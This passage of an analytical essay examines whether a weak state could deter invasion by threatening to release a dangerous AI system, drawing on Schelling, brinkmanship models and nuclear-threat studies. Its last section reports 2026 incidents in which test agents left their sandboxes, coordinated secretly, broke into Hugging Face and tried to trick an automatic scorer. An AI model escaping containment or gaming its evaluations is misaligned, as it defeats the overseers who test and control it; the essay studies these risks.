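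W might not even have to loosen its containment of the AI. Containment depends on equipment and on the engineers who monitor the system, the guards who control access to it, and the technicians who keep it off outside networks. An invasion would scatter these people. One of them might copy the system to keep it out of S's hands, or connect it to a network in the hope that it would somehow help. W's government could sincerely oppose all of this and be unable to stop it. Schelling observed that a threat of this sort can exist without anyone intending it, as a by-product of what states do in a crisis anyway. Here the danger would grow as S's troops advanced, and it would be credible even if S doubted that W was willing to die. This seems to be the most plausible version of W's threat.

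However, war might also make the system safer. A nuclear reactor needs electricity to stay cool, so cutting its power makes an accident more likely, whereas an AI system stops when its data centre loses power. S could bomb the power supply early and hope that the AI has not already escaped.

Johnson (2023), in *Nuclear Brinkmanship in AI-Enabled Warfare*, considers both sides of the argument for automated nuclear launch. He suggests that when the danger comes from outside the two governments, a crisis becomes less of a test of wills, and a leader loses less reputation and status by stepping back. That would help W, because S's leaders could tell their public that they had avoided a hazard, which sounds better than having given in to a weaker country. But Johnson concludes that the risks of playing Schelling's game in AI-enabled warfare outweigh any likely bargaining benefit.

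Johnson also describes two biases that would weaken the threat. Leaders overestimate their own control over events, and they tend to see adversaries as more centralised and disciplined than they are. S's leaders might therefore assume that W's engineers have the system under control, whatever W says, or that their own engineers could deal with it. Johnson acknowledges that there is little evidence on nuclear escalation, and that his arguments, like Schelling's, are mostly deductive.

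Kluth's commentary of September 2026 applies Schelling to the AI race, not to a deliberate threat, but its point about fear also matters for W. In Schelling's room full of gasoline, the people holding the matches are afraid of fire. Kluth compares the latest AI systems to matches that make their own sparks and build new matches, and notes that AI does not necessarily share the human instinct to avoid catastrophe. Payne makes a similar point about two opposing machines, neither of which would feel intimidated by the other. Brinkmanship works on S and W because either can become frightened and back away from the danger, but neither can do so after a release.

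### Which form of the threat fits

The kind of risk Schelling describes has to rise when S advances and fall when S stops. Kluth also recalls Kennedy's image of a nuclear sword of Damocles, hanging by a thread that accident, miscalculation or madness could cut at any moment. Even a terrifying danger gives S no reason to hold back if it stays the same whatever S does. The three forms of W's threat differ in how far they avoid this problem.

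A leader's order to release the system fits Schelling's view badly, because S can bet that the leader will reconsider. Schelling did allow that governments are partly unpredictable even when their leaders are calm, since a decision can depend on who happens to be in the room, which studies are finished, and how a subordinate uses delegated authority. Any order therefore involves some chance. But he warned against relying on uncertainty about one's own motives, because a rival is frightened by uncertainty about events.

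An automatic trigger has the opposite problem. Payne compares a fully automatic system, which leaves nothing to chance, to a driver in a game of chicken who throws the steering wheel out of the window. The risk stays low until S crosses the line, then jumps to near certainty. If the trigger fires as soon as S attacks, S cannot lower the risk by withdrawing.

W could use a lottery to make release possible rather than certain after an attack. A device would draw a number each day, release the system only if a particular number came up, and stop drawing when S withdrew. If the daily chance were one in a thousand, the total risk over a ten-day war would be just under 1 per cent, almost exactly the risk that deters S when G is 1 and L is 100. This is Schelling's black box with an AI system inside, and on paper it fits his account well. Schelling suggested that such a box might be less risky the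 more automatic it was, because the enemy would have less reason to prolong the danger in the hope that its owner would give in. W would still have to build a device that can tell a withdrawal from a pause, and persuade S that it works as described.

Loosened containment looks most like rocking the boat, and Schelling's argument seems to fit it best. He compared a 1 per cent weekly risk of disaster with steady damage of 1 per cent of a disaster each week, which the other side can end by complying. But W may not be able to set the risk at 1 per cent a week. Its engineers probably know that fewer safeguards mean more danger, but they may not know whether the danger grows gradually or whether the containment holds until they remove one particular safeguard and then fails at once. In the second case W, like the driver whose car has no moderately dangerous speed, has no moderate level of risk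 to choose.

An AI system's escape is also harder to detect than the capsizing of a rowing boat. A copy might leave W's data centre days before anyone notices, and tightening the containment after that would achieve nothing. S therefore cannot be sure that withdrawing would make it safer, and if S suspects that the system is already out, it loses its main reason to withdraw.

W also faces a dilemma over who can end the risk. Schelling thought it best if only the enemy's retreat could calm the situation, because otherwise the two sides end up in a contest of nerves. If W can tighten the containment whenever it likes, S can wait for W to lose its nerve, but if W gives up that ability, it can no longer reward S for leaving. Nuclear crises mostly avoid this problem because the risk of a clash or misunderstanding falls on its own when troops go home. Containment that weakens because of an invasion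 shares that advantage to some degree, since the engineers can go back to work if the invasion stops.

### Contests of nerve and the speed of the attack

Economists and political scientists have turned Schelling's images into formal models, which help show when W would win a contest of nerves and when S could avoid one. *Brinkmanship and Nuclear Deterrence* (Nalebuff, 1986) models the conflict as a war of attrition, in which each side repeatedly decides whether to stay in a little longer.

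The same logic applies to W. Suppose that loosened containment creates a 1 per cent risk of catastrophe each week, and that a catastrophe would mean a loss of 100 for either side. Each week of waiting then carries an expected loss of 1. S gains only 1 if W gives way, so it should wait only if it is almost sure that W will give way that week. W saves 20 if S withdraws, so it should hold on if it sees at least a one-in-twenty chance of S withdrawing that week. A weak state can therefore outlast a strong one because it has more at stake, and the strength of its army hardly matters.

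S can also raise the shared risk. Dixit, McAdams and Skeath (2023), in *We haven't got but one more day*, analysed the Cuban missile crisis as a two-sided game of chicken that develops over time. If W loosened containment, S might respond by moving bombers within range of the data centre, which would frighten W's engineers and perhaps make an escape more likely. W would then have to decide whether to continue.

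Military strength plays little part in the standard theory. Powell (2015), in *Nuclear Brinkmanship, Limited War, and Military Power*, argued that this was largely an assumption, and that leaders in some real crises had faced a trade-off between power and risk. In his model, a challenger that commits more force also raises the risk of escalation. His main result is that the challenger uses less force when the defender is more likely to be the more resolute side. If that holds for W, a threat that fails to prevent an attack could still be useful, because S might send a smaller force that W would have a better chance of resisting with ordinary weapons.

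Schram (2025), in *Conflicts that Leave Something to Chance*, finds that the risk of nuclear war can give a challenger a reason to attack harder. His model assumes that a war carries a steady risk of a nuclear exchange for as long as it lasts, and that one-sided wars end sooner than evenly matched ones, so a challenger can reduce the total risk by winning quickly. He thinks this helps explain why the Soviet Union crushed the Hungarian revolution so forcefully in 1956, despite the possibility of Western intervention.

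In Schram's model, if n is the rate at which wars turn nuclear, α scales the rate at which they end by ordinary means, and p is the defender's chance of winning, then the chance that a war ends in a nuclear exchange is

n / (n + α / (p × (1 − p))).

If a release replaces the nuclear exchange and n is a tenth of α, a war between equals, with p at 50 per cent, ends in a release about 2.4 per cent of the time. If W has only a 5 per cent chance of winning, the figure drops to about 0.5 per cent. S holds back only when it fears a risk of roughly 1 per cent or more, so the same AI system that would protect an equal fails to protect W. Weak states need this threat most, but S can overrun them before the risk has had time to build up.

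Schram's model covers two nuclear-armed states fighting over something neither would start a nuclear war to keep, so it fits a war over W's survival less well. Whether Schram or Powell is right about this case depends on what would let W's system out. If the containment weakens day by day, a short war is safer for S, but if it fails when bombs hit the data centre or troops reach the gates, a massive attack may be the most dangerous thing S could do. Schram leaves to future research the possibility that a bigger first strike brings more risk of escalation.

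He also shows that the risk can weaken the defender's will to fight. For deterrence to work in his model, the challenger must find war too damaging, and the defender must prefer fighting to giving in. The risk of a nuclear exchange makes war less attractive to both. Using the same numbers and ignoring the ordinary losses from fighting, W would resist S however poor its chances of winning if a release added 100 to its losses. If a release added 1,000, W would need an 80 per cent chance of winning before it made sense to resist. W's government might then surrender in the first few hours to save its people from its own system, and S might attack because it expected W to surrender.

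## Whether a rival would believe the threat

The calculations so far assume that much of what W says is true. S holds back if an attack would bring more than about a 1 per cent chance of a release, but it first has to judge whether W has such a system, whether an attack would let it out, and whether its escape would be a catastrophe. A sceptical government has good reasons to doubt each of these.

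### Why S might not believe it

Once S has attacked, W gains nothing by releasing the AI, so the people W's leader needs to carry out the release have as much reason to reconsider as the leader does. Whoever opens the containment probably has a family who would have to live with the results. A nuclear missile crew can at least hope that their own city survives. S could also promise amnesty and safe passage to any engineer who keeps the system contained. So S may expect the release to fail even if it thinks W's leader is reckless enough to order it.

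W also has a strong incentive to bluff. The political scientists Schwartz and Horowitz (2026) point out in *Putting Armageddon on Autopilot* that if automating nuclear launch helps a government in a crisis, some governments will claim to have done it without taking the risk. The temptation is greater for W. In the earlier example, accidents accounted for 2 of W's expected loss of 3.2 after making its threat, and W avoids that part of the loss if it only pretends to have the system. So even if S assumes that W is rational and desperate, it can conclude that W probably doesn't have the system.

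Nuclear states can usually settle such doubts by testing a weapon. W cannot release its system as a test, and other kinds of proof are dangerous. Schwartz and Horowitz expect that no state would share the source code of an automated launch system, because an enemy might find a weakness in it. W would have the same worry about its AI. If W let S's experts examine the AI, they would learn where it runs, which would help S bomb it, and they might copy it, which would let S's engineers practise containing it. W could instead let neutral evaluators examine the AI and publish only what it can do. But their findings, like any safe demonstration, would not show that W cannot control the AI, and S might decide that a capable system is worth stealing.

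Finally, S may believe everything W says about the system and still not be frightened, if its leaders agree with the experts who expect a release to do little harm. A state that threatens a nuclear strike does not have to persuade its rival that nuclear weapons are dangerous.

### The record of nuclear threats

Nuclear weapons provide the only real record of threats on a similar scale. Todd Sechser and Matthew Fuhrmann's 2017 book *Nuclear Weapons and Coercive Diplomacy* examined more than 200 cases in which one state explicitly threatened another to make it change its behaviour, and found that nuclear-armed states succeeded no more often than other states. A Cato Institute summary with the same title reports that nuclear states have no extra leverage in territorial disputes and are as likely as other states to make concessions in high-stakes confrontations.

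Sechser and Fuhrmann's explanation is that using a nuclear weapon would harm the user so much that nobody believes a threat to do so over a dispute that does not endanger the user's survival. But they think nuclear threats made in self-defence can be both credible and persuasive.

W's threat seems to fall under that exception, because W fears an invasion. But a nuclear state that is being invaded could gain from using its weapons, since it might destroy the invading army or hurt the invader badly enough to make it stop while the state still has missiles left. W's survival is also at stake, but a release would not help W survive. If W later used its system to demand territory or trade concessions, its threat would no longer fall under the exception.

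By contrast, Kroenig (2013), in *Nuclear Superiority and the Balance of Resolve*, argues that a state with a larger nuclear arsenal than its opponent is more willing to risk brinkmanship and so tends to win crises. His later chapter *The Correlates of Nuclear Crisis Outcomes* covers 52 pairs of opposing nuclear states in crises and finds that the superior state was over ten times more likely to achieve its basic goals. But in an H-Diplo/ISSF roundtable on Kroenig's book, the nuclear strategist Charles Glaser argued that Kroenig had not overturned the older view that superiority matters little once each side can destroy the other. The Stimson Center's *Why Strategic Superiority Still Doesn't Matter* (2026) objects that the theory treats a few unique events as interchangeable data points. According to *How to Think About Nuclear Crises* (2019), studies disagree on whether nuclear weapons have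 no effect, a limited effect or a substantial effect on how crises end, which is unsurprising because different crises follow different logics.

If Kroenig is right, the side that expects to lose less in a catastrophe has the advantage, even if it is weaker. If a release would mainly wreck computer networks, a poor, isolated W would lose less than a rich S and might hold out longer. If a release would kill everyone, neither side has this advantage. But most of the nuclear states in either record had tested their weapons openly. The records are therefore little help in predicting how a government would react to a weapon that may not exist, which is S's main difficulty with W.

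### Taking the choice away

An automatic trigger, like the one in Kahn's machine, answers the first objection, because nobody has to decide after the attack whether to carry out the threat. *Delegating Destruction* (Schwartz and Horowitz, 2026) applies this argument to nuclear weapons. Governments have other ways to make nuclear threats more believable, such as threatening in public, keeping missiles on hair-trigger alert or letting officers launch without further orders. With all of these, a person still has to decide to launch, which would arguably be irrational.

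Automation does not remove the human choice, though. Schwartz and Horowitz acknowledge that people would have to design the system, switch it on and perhaps refrain from overriding it, and that leaders may hate to give up control. But the choice comes earlier, when it is easier to make, because W's leader can switch on an automatic trigger in peacetime while hoping that it never fires. S then has to judge whether the leader really did so and whether there is a hidden way to switch it off, which S knows a prudent leader would want.

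S can look for indirect evidence. Schwartz and Horowitz suggest that a claim to have automated nuclear launch would be more believable from a government that is losing a war and needs to gamble, or from an autocrat who does not trust his own army. A leader who makes the claim in public puts his reputation behind it, and spies or intercepted messages may help to confirm it. If S catches a state bluffing, that state's next threat will be harder to believe. Horowitz (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence and the Future of Strategic Stability*, argues that nuclear states are more likely to integrate AI into their nuclear forces in dangerous ways when they have little confidence that they could strike back. By that reasoning W, which cannot strike back at all, has a very believable motive, but S can't infer from the motive whether W has built anything.

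Delegating the decision to people is a weaker version of the same reply. An officer who has lost contact with the capital and thinks the country is finished might carry out the threat when the leader would not, but he might also refuse. In 1983 Stanislav Petrov, a Soviet officer, saw a warning of an American missile attack, judged it a computer error, and did not report it as an attack. In a real war, W would be relying on its engineers to be less scrupulous than Petrov.

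### Perimeter and the American "dead hand"

At least one government has gone a long way towards taking its leaders out of the decision. The Soviet Union developed a system called Perimeter, also known as Dead Hand, so that it could retaliate even if an American strike killed its leadership. According to Schwartz and Horowitz, once someone activated the system, it used radiation, seismic and air pressure sensors to look for signs of a nuclear explosion on Soviet territory. If it detected one and the communications link to the leadership was down, it treated the leaders as dead and passed the authority to launch to a lower-ranking official in a protected bunker.

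Horowitz notes that experts disagree about how Perimeter functioned and whether the Soviet Union ever fully deployed it. According to most accounts, the system first notified the General Staff and waited for a reply. If none came, it gave launch authority to local commanders and fired communication rockets that carried the order to strike. It may still exist in some form.

Perimeter only partly supports the replies to the sceptics. It shows that a government which feared a decapitating strike was prepared to let sensors and a dead telephone line start the process of nuclear retaliation. But by the usual description it left the last step to a human, although a fully automatic system would have been a stronger commitment. The Soviet government also kept Perimeter secret, so its purpose was to guarantee retaliation, not to make a threat more believable. Its history therefore offers no evidence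 about whether Washington would have believed an announcement.

Two American deterrence specialists, Lowther and McGiffin (2019), argued in *America Needs a “Dead Hand”* that the United States should have something similar. The American system for commanding nuclear forces dates from the Cold War, when missiles launched from deep inside Soviet territory gave the president enough time to react. Lowther and McGiffin argued that hypersonic weapons, stealthy cruise missiles and AI-enabled weapons could leave too little time to detect an attack, decide and send orders, and they proposed a command system that uses AI. Field (2019), in *Strangelove redux*, summed up the proposal as giving AI control over the launch button. Lowther and McGiffin renewed their call five years later in War on the Rocks' *America Needs a Dead Hand More than Ever*, pointing to the growth of China's arsenal and Russia's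 threats over Ukraine.

The American government has instead made some public commitment to keep humans in control of nuclear weapons, as have Britain, France and China, but Russia has not. This fits Horowitz's argument about motive, because the United States has submarines that would survive a first strike and so has less need for a dead hand. W would find the argument for one much more persuasive than Washington has.

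### North Korea's law

North Korea is closer to W's position, and it has made its threat publicly. In September 2022 it passed a law on its nuclear forces that confirmed Kim Jong Un's sole authority over their use. *North Korea Passes Nuclear Law* (Davenport, 2022) reports that the law also contains the clause, mentioned earlier, on striking "automatically" if an attack endangers the command system, and that the strike would follow a plan drawn up beforehand. Davenport reads this as an attempt to deter a strike on the leadership by showing that such a strike would not stop the missiles. South Korea and the United States had simulated one in joint exercises.

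North Korea's 2022 nuclear law already contained an automatic-strike clause nearly identical to the one that news stories in 2026 described as new. Fox News' *North Korea updates constitution to require automatic nuclear strike* attributed it to the revised constitution, and accounts by IBTimes UK and AFP presented it as a change to the nuclear law in March. Because the clause predates the attacks on Iran's leadership in early 2026, those attacks cannot explain why North Korea adopted it, though they may have drawn attention to it.

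The new element in the constitution is a provision on delegation. The Institute for the Study of War's *North Korea’s Constitutional Amendments Cement the Regime’s Strategic Posture* (2026) compares the old and new texts. The earlier constitution gave Kim, as chairman of the State Affairs Commission, command of all the armed forces. Article 89 of the new one gives the chairman command of the nuclear forces specifically, and adds that he "may also delegate authority to use nuclear forces" to the state nuclear command organisation. The article does not mention an automatic strike. North Korea's parliament adopted the changes in March 2026, and South Korea's government released a text in May. Reddy (2026), in *North Korea posts text of revised constitution, confirming Kim’s expanded powers*, reports that an official North Korean website published the full text in November.

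Analysts disagree about how much Article 89 matters. 38 North's *Quick Take* (2026) considers it highly probable that the article only makes public what North Korea had planned for years. *North Korea adds territorial clause, expands nuclear powers* (Kwon, 2026) quotes Park Won-gon, a professor of North Korean studies in Seoul, who thinks the arrangement could let a nuclear response go ahead automatically even if Kim could not make a decision. The Business Standard's *Kim Jong Un's 'decapitation' fears shine through* reports the analyst Ankit Panda's suggestion that "automatically" in the 2022 law might refer to standing orders for a senior official to authorise the strike if Kim were killed.

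The same uncertainty would surround W's trigger. Kim has an obvious motive to make retaliation certain and an equally obvious one to keep sole control of the weapons, since an officer who can launch without him has some power over him. The Institute for the Study of War says it is unclear whether he would be willing to delegate launch authority in practice. Foreign governments have to guess from his published laws and whatever their intelligence services know.

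South Korea and the United States showed no sign of retreat in their public reaction to North Korea's 2022 nuclear law. South Korea's defence ministry promised an overwhelming response to any attempt to use nuclear weapons, and the two governments jointly called the law escalatory and destabilizing. South Korea's strategy still includes precision strikes on missile launchers and on the leadership. The law may have made both governments more cautious in private. The absence of attacks on North Korea's leaders since 2022 is weak evidence of this, because nobody had attacked them in the decades before the law either.

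North Korea also had a large advantage over W because it had tested nuclear weapons. Its enemies only had to guess whether it would use them without Kim, while W has to convince S about both the trigger and the weapon.

### How much belief is enough

W does not need S to be sure. Call r the chance, in S's judgement, that W has the system and that an attack really could let it out. Call q the chance of a release if the threat is real. With the earlier figures, in which S would gain 1 by attacking and lose 100 in a catastrophe, the threat deters when

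r × q > 1/101.

If q is 5 per cent, r has to exceed about 20 per cent for the threat to deter S. S can put the odds that W is bluffing at nearly four to one and still do better to hold back.

This addresses sceptics who demand proof, but not those who don't fear AI. Let c be the chance that a release would be catastrophic, and suppose that otherwise it would do S no harm. The condition becomes r × q × c > 1/101. The table gives the value that r must exceed for the threat to work.

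| Chance of release if the threat is real | Release certainly catastrophic | 30% likely to be catastrophic | 10% likely to be catastrophic |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 20% | 66% | The threat cannot work |
| 20% | 5% | 17% | 50% |
| 90% (automatic trigger) | 1.1% | 3.7% | 11% |

An automatic trigger greatly lowers the confidence S needs in the threat before it should hold back. Even a government that sees only a 10 per cent chance of catastrophe should hold back if it is more than 11 per cent confident that the trigger is real. But S is probably less likely to believe in an automatic trigger than in carelessly guarded containment, because leaders rarely give up control. It is hard to say which effect is larger.

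S's belief also depends on how often states in W's position would lie. Suppose S begins by thinking there is a 5 per cent chance that W has such a system, and that W would certainly announce it if it did. If W would always make the same announcement without the system, S learns nothing from it, and r stays at 5 per cent. If W would bluff half the time, r rises to about 9.5 per cent. It reaches 20 per cent only if W would bluff no more than about a fifth of the time. So W needs bluffing to be risky enough that states in its position would rarely do it. It probably is somewhat risky, since a government that makes this threat will alarm its neighbours and perhaps attract sabotage whether or not it has a system. But a state that expects an invasion anyway may not care much about those risks.

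S also has a reason to set a higher threshold for belief than the formula gives. If S gives way to a claim that it thinks is 80 per cent likely to be false, other weak states will notice and some will make the same claim, most of them lying. S would then lose more by giving way than the territory it fails to take, so it would need to be more confident that a threat was real before giving way made sense. A government that expected many such threats might quite reasonably adopt a policy of ignoring any that came without proof, though this would be dangerous if one of them were real.

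### Testing automated threats on voters and politicians

In *Delegating Destruction*, Schwartz and Horowitz report three experiments that come closest to testing these arguments directly. They preregistered their hypotheses before seeing the results and surveyed only people in the United Kingdom.

Respondents read a scenario set in 2030. The war in Ukraine ended in 2025, Vladimir Putin still leads Russia, and Russia has invaded Estonia, a NATO member. Putin publicly threatens to launch at least one nuclear weapon at military or civilian targets in Britain and other European countries at the first sign that NATO is using missiles or strike aircraft against his forces in Estonia. Some respondents read that Putin would make the final decision to launch, and others that Russia's AI systems would launch automatically if its early-warning systems detected a NATO attack. In both versions, British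 and American intelligence agencies confirm that Putin has given the order, and in the automated version they also confirm that the system is switched on.

The researchers then asked how likely Russia was to use a nuclear weapon if NATO crossed the line, whether Britain should join in crossing it, and how likely Russia was to use a nuclear weapon by mistake even if NATO did not cross it.

The first study, in September 2023, used 800 members of the public. The second, in February 2024, used about 1,060 and left out the sentence saying that a computer, rather than Putin, would make the final decision. Schwartz and Horowitz thought this sentence might have exaggerated the effect, because a real system could include an override. The third study, in October 2024, used 117 Members of Parliament (MPs). Because there were so few MPs, the researchers showed each one both versions in random order.

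| Effect of automation | Study 1: public | Study 2: public | Study 3: MPs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nuclear use seemed likelier if NATO crossed the line | Yes, by 12.3 points | Yes | No, about 39% either way |
| Respondents were readier to back down | Yes | Not significantly | Yes, by 9 points |
| An accident seemed likelier | Yes, by over 13 points | Yes | Not significantly |

In the first study, 20 per cent of people who read about an automated threat strongly opposed crossing the line, compared with 10.9 per cent of those who read about a human-controlled one. The two researchers' August 2026 article reports an increase in belief of over 13 points among the public, slightly more than the 12.3 points in the first study.

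The MPs gave the most puzzling answers. They became more willing to back down but no more convinced that Russia would use nuclear weapons. Schwartz and Horowitz suggest that the MPs may have felt less certain of their estimate when a machine was involved, and so wanted to avoid the worst outcome. They compare this to Pascal's wager, in which a possible infinite loss outweighs any finite one. They also suggest that the MPs may have thought it easier to explain a retreat to voters if they could point to something unprecedented.

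Both explanations are guesses that the study did not test. MPs who saw both versions may also have worked out what the researchers were looking for, although Schwartz and Horowitz cite evidence that designs of this kind are generally sound. If automation had no effect, a difference of 9 points among 117 people would arise by chance about one time in fifty, so the result is reasonable but not overwhelming evidence of an effect. Only the first study found both effects that the theory predicts.

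The scenario was arguably a hard test in some respects, since Britain has its own nuclear weapons and a treaty obligation to defend Estonia, and Putin has not carried out earlier nuclear threats. In other respects it was easier, since Russia has built a semi-automatic system before and has shown in Ukraine that it will bear enormous losses. Even so, between 42 and 47 per cent of the public in the first study supported crossing the line, which is hard to reconcile with the idea that a 1 per cent risk of catastrophe would be enough to deter. Many supporters may have thought that Russia was bluffing, or have cared a great deal about Estonia and NATO. But it is also possible that people do not multiply small probabilities by large losses in the way the formula assumes.

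Schwartz and Horowitz had expected automation to produce a backlash, in the form of greater fear of Russia, more support for military spending and less for nuclear disarmament. In the published results, automated threats had none of these effects compared with human-controlled ones. Schwartz and Horowitz think this was partly because Russia already seemed so threatening in both versions that there was little room for an increase. *Out of the Loop*, their earlier preprint (Schwartz and Horowitz, 2025), also compared automated threats with vague ones that did not mention nuclear use explicitly, and found a backlash among the public. That comparison is more relevant to W, which would be introducing a new danger where S had seen none rather than switching from one explicit threat to another, so W should expect a backlash.

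### From nuclear threats to AI

The experiments took as given what W would have most trouble proving. The researchers told respondents that their own intelligence agencies had confirmed that the system existed. In practice, S's agencies might report that W probably has nothing, or might disagree among themselves. Schwartz and Horowitz say that uncertainty about whether the system is on could reduce the effect, and leave its precise role to future research. As a very rough guide, if the increase of 12.3 points shrank in proportion to belief, a threat that S thought 20 per cent likely to be real would add about 2.5 points. That is still above 1 per cent, but no experiment has shown that people who half believe a threat react half as strongly.

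Nobody in the study needed persuading that a nuclear weapon would do terrible harm, and the automated threat changed only who would decide to launch. With an AI release, S would have to judge both the trigger and the weapon, and people who doubt that software can cause a catastrophe might not react to the trigger at all. If the MPs wanted an excuse, an AI threat might also give them a weaker one. Voters understand the danger that a computer might launch nuclear missiles, but a leader who says that the army stopped at the border because the enemy's AI might escape would have to hope that voters already feared such a thing.

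Some differences favour W. Russia was the aggressor in the scenario and was using its threat to keep what it had seized, whereas W would be defending itself, which on Sechser and Fuhrmann's account makes a threat easier to believe. The threat in the study was also to launch "at least one" weapon, but W would be threatening harm that might have no limit. Respondents found an explicit threat more credible than an implicit one, which suggests that W would do better to state its threat plainly than to hint at it.

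The general finding that probably carries over best is that taking people out of the decision can make a threat somewhat more frightening to some audiences, and not always because they find it more believable. Schwartz and Horowitz describe changes of 9 to 13 points as meaningful but modest, and stress that many respondents did not change their minds.

The results on accidents are harder to interpret in W's favour. In the first study, automation raised the perceived chance of nuclear use by 12.3 points if NATO crossed the line, and the perceived chance of a mistaken launch by slightly more if it did not. Under the condition (p − a) × H > G, only the difference between those two risks is a reason to hold back, and the difference hardly changed. Schwartz and Horowitz suggest that fear of an accident might still encourage the target to back down. That makes sense if backing down would end the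 crisis and lead Russia to switch the system off. But backing down would not remove the danger for S if W's system was liable to escape on an ordinary day, with no troops near the border.

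## The risk of an accident before any attack

Even if S believes everything W says and decides to leave W alone, W still has to keep its system contained for as long as it wants the protection. People who plan nuclear command call a similar difficulty the always/never problem. A weapon must always work when its government orders it to, even after an enemy has wrecked most of the command system, and must never work at any other time, whether because of a fault, a false alarm or an officer acting alone.

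Most measures that help with one requirement harm the other. If launching takes a code and two people, a lone officer cannot start a war, but an attack may kill one of the two and prevent retaliation. If many officers can launch on their own authority, some will probably survive to do it, but one of them might launch before any attack. The Soviet Perimeter system was a compromise because it could pass launch authority down to a bunker, but only after somebody had switched it on. W has to find its own compromise for releasing the AI.

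### Storing something that can act

The "never" half is easier with a nuclear warhead because a stored warhead does nothing, while W's containment has to hold against the AI system itself as well as against intruders. W chose this system for its threat because nobody could control it after release. The system already has the traits that would make it uncontrollable, such as persistence or skill at breaking into computers, while it is in W's data centre, so a system better suited to the threat is also harder to contain.

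W's engineers would struggle to say how safe the containment is. In aviation and nuclear power, companies make a safety case, a structured argument with evidence that the remaining risk is acceptable. OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, published in September 2026, treats safety cases for AI as an aspiration and acknowledges that it is hard to make them as rigorous as in those industries, because new complexity emerges at each new level of capability. OpenAI's *How we measure alignment* adds that developers cannot test a model in every situation it might meet, and that a model may recognise a test and change its behaviour. The tests still have some value, because models that scored better on one of them also tended to behave better in ordinary use. But W needs to know how its system would behave once nobody could recall it, and W could find that out only by releasing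 it.

I think W's best answer to this problem is to switch the system off, which would remove most of the risk of escape. An AI model is a large file, and a file on a disk in a safe is as inert as a stored warhead.

It protects much less against theft, because a thief can copy a file and leave the original in place. It also makes the "always" half harder. After an attack, W would have to load the file onto enough working computers, with power and a network connection, while S was bombing its data centres and power stations. Suppose W would succeed in only one attack in a hundred. In the earlier example, S holds back only if it expects a release in more than one attack in 101, so a 1 per cent chance would deter S only if it had almost no doubt that the system exists and would be catastrophic.

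W must also have run the system already, first to train it and then often enough to learn that it was dangerous. The 2026 incidents at AI companies happened mostly during training and testing.

### How a small monthly risk adds up

Suppose W keeps its system running, or half-ready, and the chance of an escape is 0.5 per cent a month. The chance of getting through n months without one is 0.995 to the power n, so the accident risk grows like this:

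| Time | Chance of at least one escape |
|---|---|
| 1 month | 0.5% |
| 1 year | 5.8% |
| 19 months | 9.1% |
| 5 years | 26% |
| 10 years | 45% |

In the running example, the threat stops reducing W's expected loss once the accident risk reaches 8.9 per cent. W passes that point after about 19 months if its total chance of being invaded is 50 per cent, however long the period lasts.

That assumption is unfavourable to W, because a longer period usually brings more danger of invasion too. Comparing the two risks month by month is fairer. If W faces a 50 per cent chance of invasion within a year, spread evenly, the monthly chance is about 5.6 per cent. W loses 20 if it is invaded, so without the threat it expects to lose about 1.1 a month. With the threat, it expects to lose 0.5 a month from accidents and about 0.1 from the attacks that still happen, so the threat leaves it better off. But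 if the 50 per cent chance is spread over five years, W expects to lose only about 0.23 a month without the threat and about 0.52 with it.

So the same system might make sense in an acute emergency but be a mistake as a standing policy. W could in principle build it for a crisis and destroy it afterwards, but W would have to destroy every copy, and its government would have to decide that the danger had passed. A government that has feared invasion for years is unlikely to decide that quickly.

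I made up the figure of 0.5 per cent, and W would not know the true one either. To be 95 per cent confident from experience alone that the monthly risk was below 0.5 per cent, W would need about 50 years without an escape. If W faced a fixed 50 per cent chance of invasion over five years, the monthly risk would have to be below about 0.15 per cent for the threat to be worthwhile, and W would need about 160 years without an escape to establish that with the same confidence. In practice W's leaders would rely on their engineers' opinion, and the engineers might not feel free to give a discouraging one.

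The risk to everyone else grows if more states adopt this strategy. Suppose ten weak states copy W, and each accepts the 8.9 per cent accident risk at which it breaks even. If their accidents are independent, the chance that at least one system escapes is about 60 per cent, even though each state's choice looks reasonable to its own government.

### Escapes in 2026

The closest evidence about how well containment works comes from American AI companies. In July 2026, OpenAI was testing how well several of its models could hack. It ran them as agents (copies of a model that carry out long tasks by themselves) in isolated computing environments called sandboxes. The agents reached the internet and broke into Hugging Face, a platform where developers share AI models and data.

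OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) reports that in late May an internal team saw agents leaving messages for one another and reaching the internet without permission. On 4 July heavy agent activity knocked out an internal service. OpenAI's security staff opened an incident the next day, closed the route they knew about, rebuilt the service and let testing resume. By 8 July the agents were communicating with one another again, and between 11 and 13 July they broke into Hugging Face, which disclosed the intrusion on 16 July without knowing whose system was responsible. OpenAI's monitoring raised an alert on 19 July, and the next day the company connected the intrusion to its own agents.

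The leaders who handled the July outage did not know how significant the agents' messages were. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) reports that OpenAI missed, or failed to act on, several signs that its models were breaking out of their test environments.

For METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), two staff members of METR, which evaluates AI models, and Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research, which studies AI safety, spent a total of six days at OpenAI. In a summary with the same title, Greenblatt (2026) reports that about 1,200 agents in separate sandboxes used an unauthorised message board, and that about 700 of them joined the attack. Their most common reason was to learn how the automatic scorer worked so that they could trick it. OpenAI found that this work did not improve their scores, because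 the scorer did not make the check they were trying to get round.

These agents were trying to pass a test, and no human told them to leave their sandboxes. A system can escape without being hostile or having escape as its goal. But OpenAI could still stop the agents. It began ending the test runs on 19 July and later quarantined the main model. It had also deliberately run the tests with weaker safeguards than it uses for its public products. The incident was a serious failure of containment, but it fell well short of the release that W threatens.

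The investigators' agreement with OpenAI also left out how well the safeguards worked, which is the question that matters most for W. Nearly all the data they analysed came from 7 to 13 July, although the agents had been using message boards since May and kept attacking OpenAI's own systems after 13 July.

Anthropic, a rival company, also disclosed in July that its Claude models had reached the internet during hacking tests and gained unauthorised access to real organisations. TechRadar's *When AI finds the path you didn’t know existed* counts three such incidents. It explains that in some of the recent cases at AI companies, testers had told the models that they were in a simulation, but configuration errors had left a route to the internet open. W would face a similar risk because it would have to rehearse. If someone left a real connection in place during a drill, the system could do for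 real what W's engineers had asked it to do as an exercise.

OpenAI also stopped work more than once in 2026. Its *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026), published on 20 July, describes how the company paused internal access to a model built for long tasks after seeing failures that earlier tests had missed, and restored limited access only after adding safeguards. On 26 August, in its account of the Hugging Face break-in, OpenAI announced that it was creating more isolated sandboxes and restricting internet access. On 20 September, a model in training got past its network isolation and gained limited access to the internet. According to IT之家's *OpenAI 自曝模型失控险情*, a Chinese news summary of OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk*, the company halted training and evaluation of its most capable models for 11 days.

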